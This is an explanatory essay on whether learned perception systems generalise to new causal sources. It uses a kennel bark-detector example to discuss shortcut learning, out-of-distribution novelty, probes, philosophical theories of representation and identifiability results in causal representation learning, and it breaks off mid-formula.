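# Whether learned perception systems generalise beyond the particular causal sources in their training data

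## How a machine infers causes from sensor data, and what counts as a new source

A learned perception system is a computer program that takes raw sensor data, such as a sound recording, a medical scan or the pixels of a photograph, and infers what produced it. Engineers train the system rather than writing its rules by hand. In the simplest case, they label each recording ("dog", "tumour", "engine") and let a training procedure adjust the numbers inside a neural network until the network's outputs match the labels.

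Each recording in the training set has a source, the particular thing or process that produced it, such as one dog, one patient or one hospital's scanner. A kind is a class of sources that produce their effects in a shared way, such as dog barks. Once in use, the system receives recordings of sources that were not in its training set, and it may or may not identify them correctly. Even when it does, it may have learned something about the kind, or only something about the training examples that happens to work slightly beyond them.

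### Perception as an inverse problem

Physical causes produce sensor data through a chain of steps. When a dog barks, the sound crosses a yard, a microphone turns pressure into voltage, and software compresses the result and saves it as a file. Everything between the dog and the file is the recording channel. In medicine, the channel includes the scanner, the stain on a tissue slide and the site's working practices. A perception system has to work backwards from the file to the dog, which mathematicians call an inverse problem.

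The latent variables z are the hidden quantities that helped produce the sensor data x, such as which animal it was, the pitch of its voice, its distance and the recorder. The generator f is the true process that turns z into x, so x = f(z). *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?* (Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2026) defines visual perception as inverting f, so a system perceives correctly when its internal representation matches the latent variables, apart from harmless relabelling or rescaling. Helmholtz gave an early version of this idea in *The Facts of Perception* (1878), where he described sensations as signs of outside causes, which the mind reads through what he had earlier called unconscious inferences.

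Sometimes sensor data are not enough to identify their cause. Helmholtz pointed out that red light mixed with green-blue gives the same sensation of white as yellow mixed with ultramarine. No processing after the eye can therefore recover which mixture it was. Similarly, a microphone recording would not be enough to tell whether a bark came from a dog or a very good loudspeaker. Whether the data allow only one answer is the problem of identifiability, which has its own mathematical literature.

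Engineers can build the inverse in two ways. They can train an encoder, a network that maps data to a representation, to compute it directly. Or they can use a decoder, which maps a representation back to data, and have the system search for the latent variables that the decoder would turn into the recording it received. Brady and colleagues note that today's most successful vision models use the first method.

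### A detector trained on five dogs

Suppose a kennel owner wants a bark detector. She records five dogs, all with the same kennel recorder, which adds a faint hum to everything. For examples without barking, she uses engine noises that other people recorded at another site on other machines. A network is trained on these recordings to output "bark" or "no bark", and it classifies every training file correctly. It also classifies new recordings correctly, as long as they come from the same five dogs and the same engines in the same two places.

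At least three rules would produce this perfect score: "one of these five dogs", "a dog's bark" and "taped on the kennel recorder". The training files fit all three equally well, but new recordings can distinguish between them.

| Rule the network might have learned | A sixth dog on the kennel recorder | An engine on the kennel recorder | A sixth dog on another recorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| "One of these five dogs" | Fails | Passes | Fails |
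| "A dog's bark" | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| "Taped on the kennel recorder" | Passes | Fails | Fails |

The five-dogs rule outputs "no bark" for the sixth dog, whichever recorder is used. It correctly outputs "no bark" for the engine, since an engine is not one of the five dogs. The recorder rule correctly outputs "bark" for the sixth dog, but only because it responds to the recorder. It therefore wrongly outputs "bark" for the engine too, and it misses the sixth dog when someone tapes it on a different recorder.

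Of the three rules, only the bark rule passes the test with a sixth dog on another recorder, so that test is the hardest to pass by luck. But it is a poor diagnostic, because a failure could come from either of the other two rules. Even passing all three tests wouldn't establish that the system had learned the bark rule, since "any short, abrupt sound" would pass them too. Ruling that out would require a test with a sound such as a slammed gate.

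In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have told them apart by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, because the moons were smaller. It learned to use position, so it did well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than random guessing once the layout changed.

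They also describe a medical case similar to the kennel recorder. A classifier detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and could guess fairly well from that hospital's usual rate of pneumonia.

The right rule depends on what people want. An owner who only cares whether her own dogs are barking would be happy with the five-dogs rule, but her preference isn't recorded in the files.

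### Five grades of novelty

"New" covers several different situations, and the bark detector can run into all of them.

- A new member of a known kind: a sixth dog barks into the kennel recorder. Its voice is new but falls among the voices of the other five.
- A new combination of known factors: the training set contained engines and it contained the kennel recorder, but never an engine on that recorder. Brady and colleagues give the example of a penguin in a desert, for a system trained on penguins in snow. Correct perception in such cases goes by the name of compositional generalisation.
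- A factor value outside the trained range: a puppy barks at a higher pitch than anything in the training set.
- A new kind: a fox calls outside the fence. The right output for the bark detector is "no bark". A system with a fixed list of species that lacks foxes has no right label to give, and at best it can flag the recording as unfamiliar.
- A new recording channel: someone tapes one of the original five dogs on a phone that throws away the high frequencies.

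The order of the grades is rough and does not rank them by difficulty. A single case can also fall under more than one grade. For example, a sixth dog on another recorder is both a new member and either a new combination, if that recorder had taped the engines, or a new channel, if it had not.

Researchers use one term, out-of-distribution (OOD), for all five. The term only requires that the test data come from a different distribution than the training data. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) gives the example of a translation system trained on United Nations documents. Testing it on more United Nations documents is in-distribution, and testing it on anything else is OOD by definition. Different groups use the term differently. According to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), most work on detecting unfamiliar inputs takes it to mean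 new classes. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *OODBench*, separate this "semantic shift" from "covariate shift", where the inputs change but the labels stay the same. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (2021) uses three categories: attributes that go together only in training, attribute values that are rare in training, and values that are missing from it. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) gives an example of the first, in which the training set holds only red squares, yellow ellipses and blue hearts, while the test set holds every pairing of shape and colour.

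Success on one grade does not carry over to another. In the kennel table, the recorder rule works for a new member but fails on a new combination, while the five-dogs rule does the opposite. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) found a similar pattern outside perception, in transformers, the type of network behind language models, that had to infer a mathematical function from a few examples. They could handle functions outside the training range once that range was wide enough, but failed when the test functions were at right angles to all the training ones. A claim that a system "generalises out of distribution" is therefore hard to assess unless its author says what changed and by how much, which *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) also requires.

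It is also unclear where the distribution ends. The sixth dog is arguably in-distribution if the five dogs count as a sample of dogs in general, but not if the distribution is "recordings of these five". Gradual changes have no natural cut-off. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) discusses whether images should count as out-of-distribution after a brightness change that reduced a classifier's accuracy by about 13% but left more than 80% of its predictions correct. The problem is worse for models trained on much of the web because, as Lin and colleagues point out, outsiders mostly cannot inspect the training data to see what would be new.

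### Accuracy gaps and shortcuts

In-distribution accuracy is the share of correct outputs on recordings that the network did not train on but that come from the same distribution as its training data. These recordings are usually a random part of the data that researchers set aside. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is the same share on recordings from a different distribution. Most experiments report the gap between the two, which is in-distribution accuracy minus OOD accuracy.

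The gap alone can be misleading. On a test set made up in equal parts of the three kennel tests, a detector that follows the five-dogs rule scores 33%, compared with 100% in-distribution. A detector that follows the recorder rule gets the same two scores, so the gap is identical even though the faults are unrelated. A broken detector that outputs "bark" for every file scores 67% on the set and, if half the original files were barks, 50% in-distribution. Its gap is therefore negative, which looks better than a perfect detector's gap of zero. A report needs to give both accuracies, preferably with separate figures for each change.

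Even a large, well-measured drop can have several explanations. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists three: the new inputs may lie in a region the training data never covered, the labels may follow a different rule, or the network may rely on a shortcut. For the bark detector, the new input could be a mastiff whose voice is far below the range of the five dogs, a new owner could count howls as barks, or the network could be relying on the hum of the kennel recorder.

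The hum is a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in the training data but not under other conditions. Relying on such a feature is called shortcut learning. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data from the training distribution but fails on data from a different one. They distinguish this from ordinary overfitting, where a network fails even on new data from the training distribution. The five-dogs rule is also a shortcut by this definition.

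*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) observes that the field still has no agreed definition of shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), a paper on choosing between optimisation algorithms, attempts a formal one by splitting the input into a core part and a spurious part. In training, the spurious part carries information about the label that the core part lacks, but in deployment it carries none.

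Under that definition, the hum in the kennel example is not spurious if the sound of a bark fully determines the label, because the hum then adds no further information. Yet a network could still rely on the hum alone. The definition suits noisier data, in which some barks are faint or muffled and the hum helps to predict the label. The looser definition covers both cases.

### Looking inside with a linear probe

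To look inside a network rather than only test its outputs, researchers can use a linear probe, a simple linear classifier trained on the network's frozen internal representation to see what can be read from it. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the method under that name in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. If h is the list of numbers that one layer produces for an input, the probe computes softmax(Wh + b), which converts a weighted sum of those numbers for each class into probabilities. Training adjusts only W and b, not the network, which is why Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers. On ResNet-50, a network trained to classify photographs, probe error fell from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% at the deepest layer they list.

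A good probe score needs to be compared with a baseline such as an untrained network. Alain and Bengio found that on handwritten digits, the layers of a network with random weights cut probe error from 8% to 2%. A good score also does not show that the network uses the information the probe found. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that the information may be left over from earlier processing, and later layers may never use it. For example, a probe might recover the identity of the recorder from a bark detector that does not use it. A failed probe shows only that a linear readout does not work. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that the information may still be there in a form that only a nonlinear readout can extract.

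A probe for "dog" trained on the original kennel tapes can detect the recorder's hum instead, just as the detector could, because the dog and the recorder always occur together on those tapes. To find out which one the probe detects, researchers have to test it on recordings where the two vary separately.

### What each type of evidence can establish

Work on the question ranges from philosophical argument to tests in hospitals, and these types of evidence differ a good deal in what they can settle.

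| Type of evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophical argument | What it would take for an internal state to stand for dogs, rather than for five dogs or a recorder | Whether any actual network meets the conditions |
| Mathematical results | What a learner can recover or extend to, given stated assumptions about f and the data | Whether real recordings satisfy the assumptions |
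| Controlled experiments | Which factor caused a failure, since the experimenter sets every factor | Whether the result holds for messier data |
| Trials of training methods | Whether a method beats ordinary training on a chosen shift | Whether the benefit extends to other shifts |
| Benchmarks of large pretrained models | How accuracy changes on a fixed new test set | Whether the model's training data already held similar items |
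| Observations in the field | How large the drop is in real use | Which of many simultaneous changes caused it |
| Transfer to new sound sources | Whether features from one group of animals help with another | How well the system would do without labelled examples of the new group |
| Tests of physical understanding | Whether predictions follow a law beyond the trained speeds, sizes or combinations | Whether success reflects the law or a close fit over the tested range |

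## Philosophical arguments on when a learned state represents a kind

Suppose a pattern of activity inside a trained network appears whenever a picture contains a dog. Engineers might call it the "dog" pattern, but the name doesn't establish what the pattern represents. It could represent dogs in general, only the dogs in the training set, or dogs and anything else that triggers it.

Since the 1970s, philosophers thinking mostly about brains have tried to explain what makes a thought about dogs a thought about dogs. They look for an answer in physical facts such as causes and histories, because an answer that relied on meaning would be circular. They call the pattern that stands for something a state, and what it stands for its content.

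### The disjunction problem

The simplest theory is that a state stands for whatever causes it. In 1984 the philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the best-known statement of what goes wrong with this. The argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* covers at length, has five steps:

1. Dogs cause a state D, so D stands for dogs.
2. One foggy evening, a fox causes D.
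3. Intuitively this is a mistake, because the observer has taken a fox for a dog.
4. But if D stands for whatever causes it, foxes belong to its content just as dogs do. D stands for "dog or fox".
5. The animal was indeed a dog or a fox, so there was no mistake.

Fodor called this the disjunction problem because "dog or fox" is a disjunction. By the same reasoning, every possible mistake counts as a correct response. That is a serious defect because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), many philosophers hold that a state that cannot misrepresent does not represent at all.

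Engineers can easily overlook the problem because they have labels. If a classifier outputs "dog" for a photograph that someone labelled "fox", they count an error. The error shows that the output differs from what a person wanted, but not that anything inside the network stands for dogs.

Fodor worried about content that is too wide. With a fixed training set, content can also be too narrow, as in the bark detector that responds only to the five dogs it was trained on. The simple theory is better at handling this second problem, because if a sixth dog also triggers a state, that state cannot represent only the original five.

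A related puzzle is why D stands for the dog and not for a later cause in the same chain, such as the pattern of light on the retina. The dog reflects light, the light forms the pattern, and the pattern triggers D. In a network, the grid of pixel values corresponds to the retinal pattern. A network that misses a dog photographed through an unfamiliar lens has made an error if D stands for dogs, but not if D stands for a certain pixel pattern, because that pattern was absent.

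One early repair, dating to Dennis Stampe in 1977, counts only causes that operate under normal conditions, such as good light and a clear view. Fodor objected that D might then stand for "dog in good light". The repair also does not solve the second puzzle, because dogs cast patterns on the retina in good light too. For a network, the closest thing to normal conditions is the training distribution, so the repair would leave open whether D stands for dogs or only for dogs under training conditions.

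### Learning histories and dependence between causes

Fred Dretske argued that what a learned state represents depends on how it was learned. He started from a relation he called indication, in which a state D indicates a dog if a dog is present and, given certain background conditions, P(dog | D) = 1. Indication can never be false, so Dretske used the idea of a function to explain error. During a learning period, a teacher corrects the pupil until D occurs only for dogs. D then has the function of indicating dogs, so if a fox later triggers it, D misrepresents the fox as a dog.

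Fodor raised two objections. One was that learning has no clear end, since children mix correct and incorrect uses of a word for a long time. The other was about a pupil who meets a fox just after finishing the training. The fox triggers D, and would have done so a day earlier, during training. The pupil therefore learned "dog or fox" just as much as "dog". Appealing to what the teacher meant would make the content come from the teacher's intentions, which are themselves mental states with content.

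Fodor's objection that learning has no precise end does not apply to a network that engineers train once and then freeze. His objection about the fox gets stronger, because a training set without foxes leaves the network's response to them unconstrained. A defender of Dretske could reply that a fox in the training set would have carried the label "fox", and training would have corrected the response. That is probably true, but it makes what the state represents depend on whoever wrote the label. What the state indicated during training cannot settle what it represents either. On the kennel tapes, a state D that detects the recorder's hum also satisfies P(dog | D) = 1.

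Fodor's theory, which he developed from 1987 onwards, holds that a state stands for the cause on which its other causes depend. Suppose dogs trigger a state D, and foxes trigger it only because they look like dogs. If dogs stopped triggering D, foxes would stop too. But if the observer learned to tell foxes from dogs, dogs would still trigger D, so D stands for dogs. Fodor required the dependence to hold at a single time. Otherwise, someone who learned to recognise dogs by watching foxes would have a state that stood for foxes.

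The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several objections. A microelectrode in the brain could trigger D whether or not dogs did, which breaks the one-way pattern. Look-alikes also break it. Jadeite and nephrite are different minerals, but people once could not tell them apart and called both jade. If jadeite stopped triggering a person's "jade" state, nephrite would stop too, and vice versa, so neither cause is the basic one. A deeper objection is that it's hard to see why foxes triggering D should depend on dogs triggering it unless D already means "dog".

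Fodor's theory is attractive for networks because it suggests an experiment. An engineer could retrain the bark detector until it no longer responds to the hum, then check whether it still responds to barks. She could then return to the original network, remove the response to barks instead, and check whether it still responds to the hum. If removing the response to the hum also removes the response to barks, but not the other way round, the state was tracking the hum. The experiment only approximates Fodor's condition, since retraining changes many weights at once and may replace the old response with a new one. Small patterns of added noise, invisible to people, are the network equivalent of the microelectrode, because they also trigger the "wrong" state.

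### Functions and successful behaviour

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander appeal to biological function. A heart has the function of pumping blood because natural selection favoured hearts for pumping, and a damaged heart still has that function even when it fails to pump. If a state can have the function of registering dogs in the same sense, it can also fail to perform that function, and so it can misrepresent.

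If some rabbits have neurons that fire near dogs and make them freeze, those rabbits survive more often and the neurons spread. Fodor objected that this selection is as consistent with the neurons representing "dog look-alike" as "dog", since a rabbit that freezes at anything resembling a dog survives equally often. Millikan and Neander replied that dogs explain why the neurons spread, because dogs eat rabbits and look-alikes do not. But Nicholas Agar pointed out in 1993 that the same reasoning seems to favour "predator" over "dog". PhilPapers' *teleological accounts of mental content* gives this kind of indeterminacy as the main objection to these accounts.

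Millikan and Neander disagree about what determines a state's content. Millikan thinks it depends on what the systems that use the state need in order to succeed, so the state that makes a frog snap at a fly represents food. Neander thinks it depends on what the frog's visual system has the function of responding to, so the same state represents something small, dark and moving.

Learning, like natural selection, may give states functions, so the states of a bark detector could have functions even though natural selection did not shape them. Justin Garson argues that selection can consist in some items lasting longer than others, even if none of them reproduce. On that view, the strengthening and weakening of connections in a brain would count as selection. Training a network might count too, although it adjusts one set of weights rather than choosing among competing sets.

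Even if training does give the detector a function, the reply about look-alikes no longer works. Dogs matter to rabbits because dogs eat them, but in ordinary training all that matters is that the output matches the label, so a hum that predicts the label perfectly reduces the training error as much as a bark does. The function would be more definite if the kennel owner tried many detectors and kept only those that woke her for real dogs at several different kennels.

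In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Nicholas Shea argues that the correlations that explain how a system achieves certain outcomes determine what its states represent. These are outcomes that the system achieves reliably across a range of conditions, and that evolution, learning or survival has stabilised. If a watchdog robot reliably finds dogs by day and by night, the correlation of its internal state D with dogs, rather than with good light, explains its success.

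The indeterminacy returns because several properties can still explain the same success. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* lists Shea among the many philosophers who have tried to remove it, and judges that some of the most important objections still lack a satisfactory answer. In the discussion of *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Frances Egan similarly objected that neither information-based nor function-based theories pick out content as fine-grained as people usually assume.

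Shea's theory nonetheless implies that the more conditions vary in training while the dogs remain, the fewer alternatives there are to "dog" as what the network's state represents. If every bark in the training set came through the same recorder, the recorder's hum could explain all of the network's success, but it could not if the barks came through fifty recorders with different hums.

### Natural kinds and new members

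These theories concern what a state stands for and do not explain why something learned from five dogs should hold for a sixth. Richard Boyd's account of natural kinds helps explain this.

Boyd thought of a natural kind as a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. No single property is essential. A dog that never barks is still a dog, and so is one with three legs. Dogs share ancestry, they interbreed, and their genes build bodies in similar ways, which is why fur, teeth and a certain sort of larynx tend to occur in the same animal.

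The same mechanism produced the sixth dog. Its lungs and larynx developed in much the same way as those of the other five, so its bark is likely to resemble theirs. A system that has learned the features this mechanism produces should therefore work on new members of the kind. No such mechanism links the recorder's hum to barks.

The account has limits. A mechanism makes generalisation possible, but it doesn't guarantee that a network will learn the features it produces. Mechanisms also have a limited range. In the pneumonia example, the link between a hospital's scans and its rate of disease holds only at that hospital. And it isn't always clear how finely to divide mechanisms, since dogs share some of theirs with foxes and nearly all with wolves.

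### Whether image networks form general categories

Buckner (2018), in *Empiricism without Magic*, argues that deep convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, learn general categories from examples. He starts from the old puzzle of how people get from particular triangles, whose shapes are incompatible, to triangles in general. John Locke wrote that the general idea of a triangle must be neither equilateral nor scalene, but "all and none of these at once". George Berkeley mocked him because nobody can picture such a triangle.

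Buckner's solution is a process he calls transformational abstraction. The main obstacle to recognising a chair is what engineers call nuisance variation, which is differences in position, size or angle that don't affect whether something is a chair. In raw pixels, the front view of a chair may be more similar to a view of some other object than to the rear view of the same chair. The network transforms the image in stages until views of chairs are close to each other and far from views of other things.

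In each stage, a filter first measures how strongly a feature, such as a vertical edge, is present at each position. Max-pooling then keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. Suppose the filter gives 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0 at four neighbouring positions. Pooling passes on 0.9. If the edge moves one position to the right, the values might become 0, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2, and pooling still passes on 0.9. The next stage therefore receives the edge's approximate position but not its exact one. Later stages do the same for corners, shapes and whole objects.

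As evidence, Buckner cites results on a standard set of 11,530 photographs with 20 classes of object. Various networks labelled chairs, the hardest class, with 50–70% accuracy. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks had written that no vision program could find arbitrary chairs in arbitrary images. Buckner claims only that networks form category representations, not that they have concepts with public standards of correctness. He also accepts that engineers dispute whether max-pooling in particular is necessary.

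His argument explains how a network can ignore differences that don't help with its task, but not how it would ignore a difference that helps in training and shouldn't be relied on. The output of a filter that detects the kennel recorder's hum would pass through pooling as easily as the output of one that detects barks, and training would not weaken the hum filter if it helped with the task.

In *Can Deep CNNs Avoid Infinite Regress/Circularity in Content Constitution?*, Lopes (2023) accepts Buckner's description of the networks but draws the opposite conclusion. Following Edmund Husserl, he argues that similarity cannot produce a concept. A red triangle resembles a red square in one respect and a green triangle in another, and an account based on similarity has to explain what makes the first respect redness. If it is redness because it resembles earlier cases of red-like things, those cases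 need the same explanation, and so on without end. If it is redness because all the cases are red, the explanation already relies on the concept it was supposed to produce.

On this view, a network represents only "dog-like", never "dog". Lopes borrows W. V. Quine's term "half-entities" for what it represents. As a remedy, he proposes a hybrid system in which statistical learning triggers symbols in a language of thought, an inner code that can express identity, negation and "all" or "some".

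The regress is less damaging than it looks, because a filter with fixed weights responds to a definite property of the pixels without consulting earlier cases. The weights determine the respect in which two images count as similar, but they don't guarantee that this respect is redness, or being a dog, which brings back the disjunction problem. Lopes grants that these networks regularly outperform people on a variety of tasks, so his argument doesn't predict that a bark detector will fail on a sixth dog. It is more relevant to tasks that involve identity, such as deciding whether two barks came from the same dog.

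Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, takes a position between the two. He argues that networks develop functional concept proxies, internal structures that play the same causal role as a concept in some tasks but not in others. One of his examples is a 2018 study in which David Bau and colleagues found units associated with trees inside an image generator. The more of these units they set to zero, the fewer trees appeared in the images. The units therefore played part of the causal role that a concept of trees would play.

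But other units in these image generators produced visual artifacts, such as greyish-violet smudges. Boge thinks a system that treats smudges as part of a bedroom, just like the bed, has learned correlations between pixels but has no concept of a bed. He draws a similar conclusion from a picture of a panda that a network classified as a gibbon after researchers added noise too faint for people to notice.

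Boge also raises the possibility that a network is right for reasons people cannot understand. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from his trainer. Boge's "Actually Smart Hans" is the reverse case, a network that succeeds because it tracks a real and widespread feature for which humans have no concept. The network's learned state could represent a genuine kind and work on new members of that kind, even if it matched no word an engineer might use to label it.

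Boge's evidence makes this plausible but doesn't provide a clear case. In one study, physicists trained a network to detect a simulated particle and then removed the information about the particle's mass from the data. In the simpler of their two models, the network then did no better than guessing, so it had been using the mass without being given it directly. In another study, a network that predicted the motion of a pendulum stored the damping and spring constants in two of its three internal units and left the third almost unused. Physicists already had concepts for all of these quantities. Boge points out that the pendulum network was easy to interpret only because the researchers knew which quantities to compare its units with.

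### Four observable tests

No theory of content has won general agreement, and none lets an experimenter read a state's content directly from a network. But an experimenter can test rival hypotheses about that content, such as the three kennel rules, because they predict different responses. The four tests cannot distinguish dogs from things that produce identical recordings, for the same reason that jade is a problem for Fodor. Two of the tests come from research on animal minds that Boge discusses, and the other two are adaptations made here.

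- **It accepts new members.** The state should respond to dogs that were not in the training set. This test comes from the literature. Irene Pepperberg asked Alex, a parrot, whether objects he had never seen before were the same or different in colour or shape.
- **It rejects non-members that share the training quirks.** An engine on the kennel recorder should not trigger the "dog" state. This test is an adaptation of the Clever Hans case, in which the horse's success depended on his trainer's cues.
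- **It recombines with other factors.** The state should still work when dogs appear with backgrounds, distances or recorders that never accompanied them in training. This one also comes from the literature, in a modified form. Elisabeth Camp treats the ability to recombine representations as central to having concepts. Her example is a dog that can treat the same animal as a hunting partner on one occasion and as a threat on another.
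- **It responds correctly when the cause is changed.** If an experimenter replaces the dog with a fox and keeps the recorder, distance and loudness the same, the response should stop. If she keeps the dog and changes the rest, it should continue. This is an adaptation of experiments like Bau's, which changed units inside a network, whereas here the change is to the source outside it.

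## Mathematical results on recovering hidden causes from observations

An experimenter can test what a network's state responds to by changing the scene, for example by replacing a dog with a fox. Mathematicians have worked out how much a learner that cannot make such changes, and only receives recordings, can still discover about the quantities that produced those recordings.

Most research on causality starts from variables that somebody has already chosen, such as smoking and lung cancer, but a camera supplies only pixels. In *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) described discovering high-level causal variables from low-level observations, which they called causal representation learning (CRL), as a central problem for AI. A full solution would recover the latent variables and the causal graph among them, a diagram with an arrow from each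 variable to those it directly affects. For a bark, the graph might have an arrow from the dog's body size to the pitch of its voice, but none from its size to its distance from the microphone.

### What counts as recovery

No recording can reveal that people call a variable "pitch" or measure it in hertz, so mathematicians ask for less than an exact copy of z. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) gives the usual definition. If ẑ stands for the numbers that an encoder outputs, the encoder has recovered the latent variables when

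ẑⱼ = ψⱼ(z_π(j)) for every j,

where π rearranges the variables and each ψⱼ is an invertible function of a single variable. An encoder passes if its first output is the cube of the pitch and its second is minus the body size. It fails if its outputs are pitch plus size and pitch minus size, even though it has lost no information.

A weaker standard requires recovering only blocks of variables. The encoder that outputs the sum and difference of pitch and size recovers the block {pitch, size}, because its two outputs determine both variables and depend on nothing else. Latent variables are identifiable, individually or in blocks, when the data and the assumptions allow only one answer, apart from these harmless changes.

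### Why passive recordings are not enough

Suppose a recording depends on two latent variables, the pitch z1 and the distance z2. Each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1 on a suitable scale, and the two are independent. Now define a second pair:

z1′ = (z1 + z2)/√2 and z2′ = (z1 − z2)/√2.

Both new variables have variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. For normal variables built in this way, zero covariance implies independence, so the new pair has the same distribution as the old one. On a plot, the data form a round cloud, and turning the axes by 45 degrees leaves it round.

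The new pair also explains the recordings equally well. The true generator is f, but a rival generator that converts z1′ and z2′ back to z1 and z2 and then applies f would produce the same recordings equally often. A learner that adopted the rival could reconstruct every file perfectly, and more files of the same type would never reveal the mistake. But z1′ is a poor variable to perceive, because it equals 0 both for a high-pitched bark nearby (z1 = 1, z2 = −1) and for a low-pitched bark far away (z1 = −1, z2 = 1).

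The same problem arises with distributions other than the normal. Given any two independent continuous variables, a learner can stretch the scale of each until it is normal, rotate the pair, and then undo the stretching. This gives another independent pair with the original distributions, in which each variable mixes both of the true ones. Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Block Disentanglement in CRL*, cite Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) and Locatello and colleagues (2019) for the general result that nobody can recover latent variables through an unknown nonlinear generator without further structure or more varied data. Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*, point out that this result holds even in the easier case where the latent variables have no causal links to each other.

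Linear generators are an exception. If z1 and z2 are uniform rather than normal, their plot is a square, and turning the axes by 45 degrees makes it a diamond. At the diamond's left and right corners, z2′ must be close to zero, so z1′ and z2′ are not independent and the learner can reject them. This is why theorems about linear models often assume non-normal noise.

### What a second environment adds

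Suppose the kennel owner makes a second set of recordings with a more varied group of dogs. The variance of pitch rises to 4, while the distribution of distance stays the same.

| | First set: variances | First set: covariance | Second set: variances | Second set: covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True pair (z1, z2) | 1 and 1 | 0 | 4 and 1 | 0 |
| Rotated pair (z1′, z2′) | 1 and 1 | 0 | 2.5 and 2.5 | 1.5 |

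The only change in the true pair is in one variance, but in the rotated pair both variances rose and the variables, which used to be independent, now have a correlation of 1.5/2.5 = 0.6. Even if the learner supposes that z1′ has started to affect z2′, it needs two changed mechanisms to explain the change in the rotated pair, compared with one for the true pair.

The data alone still don't rule out the rotated pair, since two mechanisms could have changed together. The learner can rule it out by assuming that only one mechanism changes between environments. If there were a third latent variable, z3, with variance 1, one extra environment would let the learner separate pitch from the other two, but it could still rotate z2 and z3 into each other. It would need another environment that changes one of those, which is roughly why many theorems require an intervention on every latent variable.

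The second environment also suggests a practical method. For any recording x, let r(x) be its probability density in the second set divided by its density in the first. Since f is the same in both sets, its distortions cancel, and only the latent variables matter:

r(x) = ½ exp(3z1²/8).

A recording with z1 = 0 is half as common in the second set, and one with z1 = 2 is about 2.2 times as common. Distance does not affect these ratios. The learner can estimate r without knowing f by training a classifier to predict which set a recording came from. It can then look for a representation in which r depends on only one coordinate. The rotated pair fails this test because z1 = (z1′ + z2′)/√2, so changing either of its coordinates changes r. Acartürk and colleagues use a version of this method on pictures of a robot arm.

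The cancellation works only if f stays the same. If the owner made the second set with a different recorder, f would differ too, unless the learner treated the recorder's properties as further latent variables. Theorems that use several environments generally assume that f is the same in all of them. This is a strict condition for data from several hospitals, because the patients and the scanners usually both differ between hospitals.

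### Perfect and soft interventions

When latent variables affect each other, the type of intervention matters. Suppose larger dogs have deeper voices, so that pitch = a × size + noise for some number a. A perfect, or hard, intervention removes this dependence. For example, the owner could electronically give each bark a random pitch, regardless of the dog's size. A soft intervention changes the dependence without removing it. A throat infection, for instance, might lower large dogs' voices more than small dogs', so that a becomes a different number b.

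Suppose the learner recovers a false variable q = pitch + c × size. Before the infection, q = (a + c) × size + noise, and during it, q = (b + c) × size + noise. This looks like a soft intervention on q, so the learner cannot tell q from pitch using these two conditions. The random pitch changes are a perfect intervention, after which pitch no longer depends on size but q still does unless c = 0, so the learner can then identify q as a mixture.

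The theorems for linear models follow this pattern. Squires and colleagues (2023) showed that when both f and the causal links are linear, one perfect intervention per latent variable is enough to recover the variables and the graph. Zhang, Wang and Gu (2026) note in *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* that the order and scale of the variables remain undetermined even then. Chen, Liu and Wang (2026) report in *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* that with one soft intervention per variable, each recovered variable may be a mixture of the true one and its ancestors, the variables that affect it directly or through others. The learner also finds out only which variables are ancestors of which, not which causal links are direct.

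Von Kügelgen and colleagues (2023) proved a theorem that allows f to be nonlinear and does not require the learner to be given the variable that each intervention changed. According to Acartürk and colleagues, the theorem requires two different perfect interventions on every variable, each changing only that variable. The learner must also be given the number of latent variables and which environments form a pair. The pairs help because the density ratio between two perfect interventions on pitch depends only on pitch, even if size normally affects pitch.

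The term "unknown interventions" therefore slightly overstates how little the learner knows. Ng and colleagues prove that, when each intervention changes one variable, knowing which environments share a target is equivalent to knowing the targets themselves, apart from the order in which the variables are labelled.

### Theorems with weaker demands

Real environments rarely differ by a single clean intervention. Ng and colleagues allow soft interventions and several simultaneous changes, and do not require the learner to know what changed. Their theorem covers nonlinear f and assumes that each latent variable is a function of its causes plus normally distributed noise, where these functions cannot be linear in every environment. The learner can then recover the whole causal graph, but some variables may remain mixed with certain direct causes.

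In a chain where body size affects larynx length, which affects pitch, the learner can recover size and larynx length separately, but its "pitch" may be a mixture of pitch and larynx length. This mixing happens when a direct cause of a variable also directly affects everything the variable affects. Pitch affects nothing in the chain, so the condition holds automatically.

The price is the number of environments. The theorem needs at least

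3n + 3e + t − 2s + 1,

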